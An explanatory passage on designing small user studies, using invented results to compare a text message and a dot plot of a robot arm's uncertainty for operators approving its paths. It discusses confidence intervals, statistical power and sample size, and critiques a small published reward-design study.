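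Suppose 12 operators each judge 50 paths with each display. Ten of the 50 are wrong, five because of an error the arm was unsure about and five because of one it was confident about. These results are invented, and the intervals assume plausible variation between operators.

| | Short message | Dot plot | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught where the arm was unsure | 36 of 60 (60%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | +15 points (−7 to +37) |
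| Errors caught where the arm was confident | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | −10 points (−31 to +11) |
| Good paths rejected | 24 of 480 (5%) | 48 of 480 (10%) | +5 points (0 to +10) |
| Time per path | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | +4 seconds (+1.5 to +6.5) |
| Workload | 40 | 46 | +6 points (−4 to +16) |

Operators caught about as many errors overall with the message (54 of 120) as with the dot plot (57). But the dot plot seems to have helped them find errors where the arm's estimate was uncertain and to have made them miss more of the others, perhaps because a tight cluster of dots looked reassuring.

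If those rates held in real use, with 20 wrong paths in every 1,000 and half of the errors confident, operators would catch 9 errors with the message and 9.5 with the dot plot. With the dot plot, they would also reject 49 more good paths and take 67 minutes longer. The message would be the better choice for approving paths, though an auditor with plenty of time might prefer the dot plot.

But 12 operators are too few to establish that those rates are real. The only clear result is that the dot plot takes longer. The measured gain was 15 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 7 to a gain of 37. If the true gain were 15 points, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four, and the designer would need around 45 operators to find it four times in five. A small test can therefore show that a display takes longer while missing a real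 benefit.

Showing each operator 20 errors of each type instead of five would narrow the margin on the first row from 22 points to about 15, but it would require 200 paths per display if the share of wrong paths stayed the same. At a realistic error rate of 2%, even ten errors would require 500 paths, which would take 67 minutes with the message and 100 with the dot plot. It makes sense to compare the displays at a high error rate first, then test only the better one at the realistic rate.

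Published experiments have the same problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for a simulated moon lander. Six saw a score for how well their weights matched an expert's choices, and five did not. The landers reached the pad 63% of the time with the score and 20% without it, and workload was 30% lower with the score. The paper reports both differences as significant, but its standard errors for landing success imply a rough 95% interval for the difference of −18 to about +100 percentage points. The score may be extremely useful, but the sample is too small to show how useful. The two coffee-cup experiments that named an uncertain feature had only 12 people each.

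Even if all 12 operators caught a confident error that each saw once, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. Twelve people are still enough to expose a serious fault. If ten of them think the dots show how much the laptop matters, the designer should change the display before recruiting anyone else.
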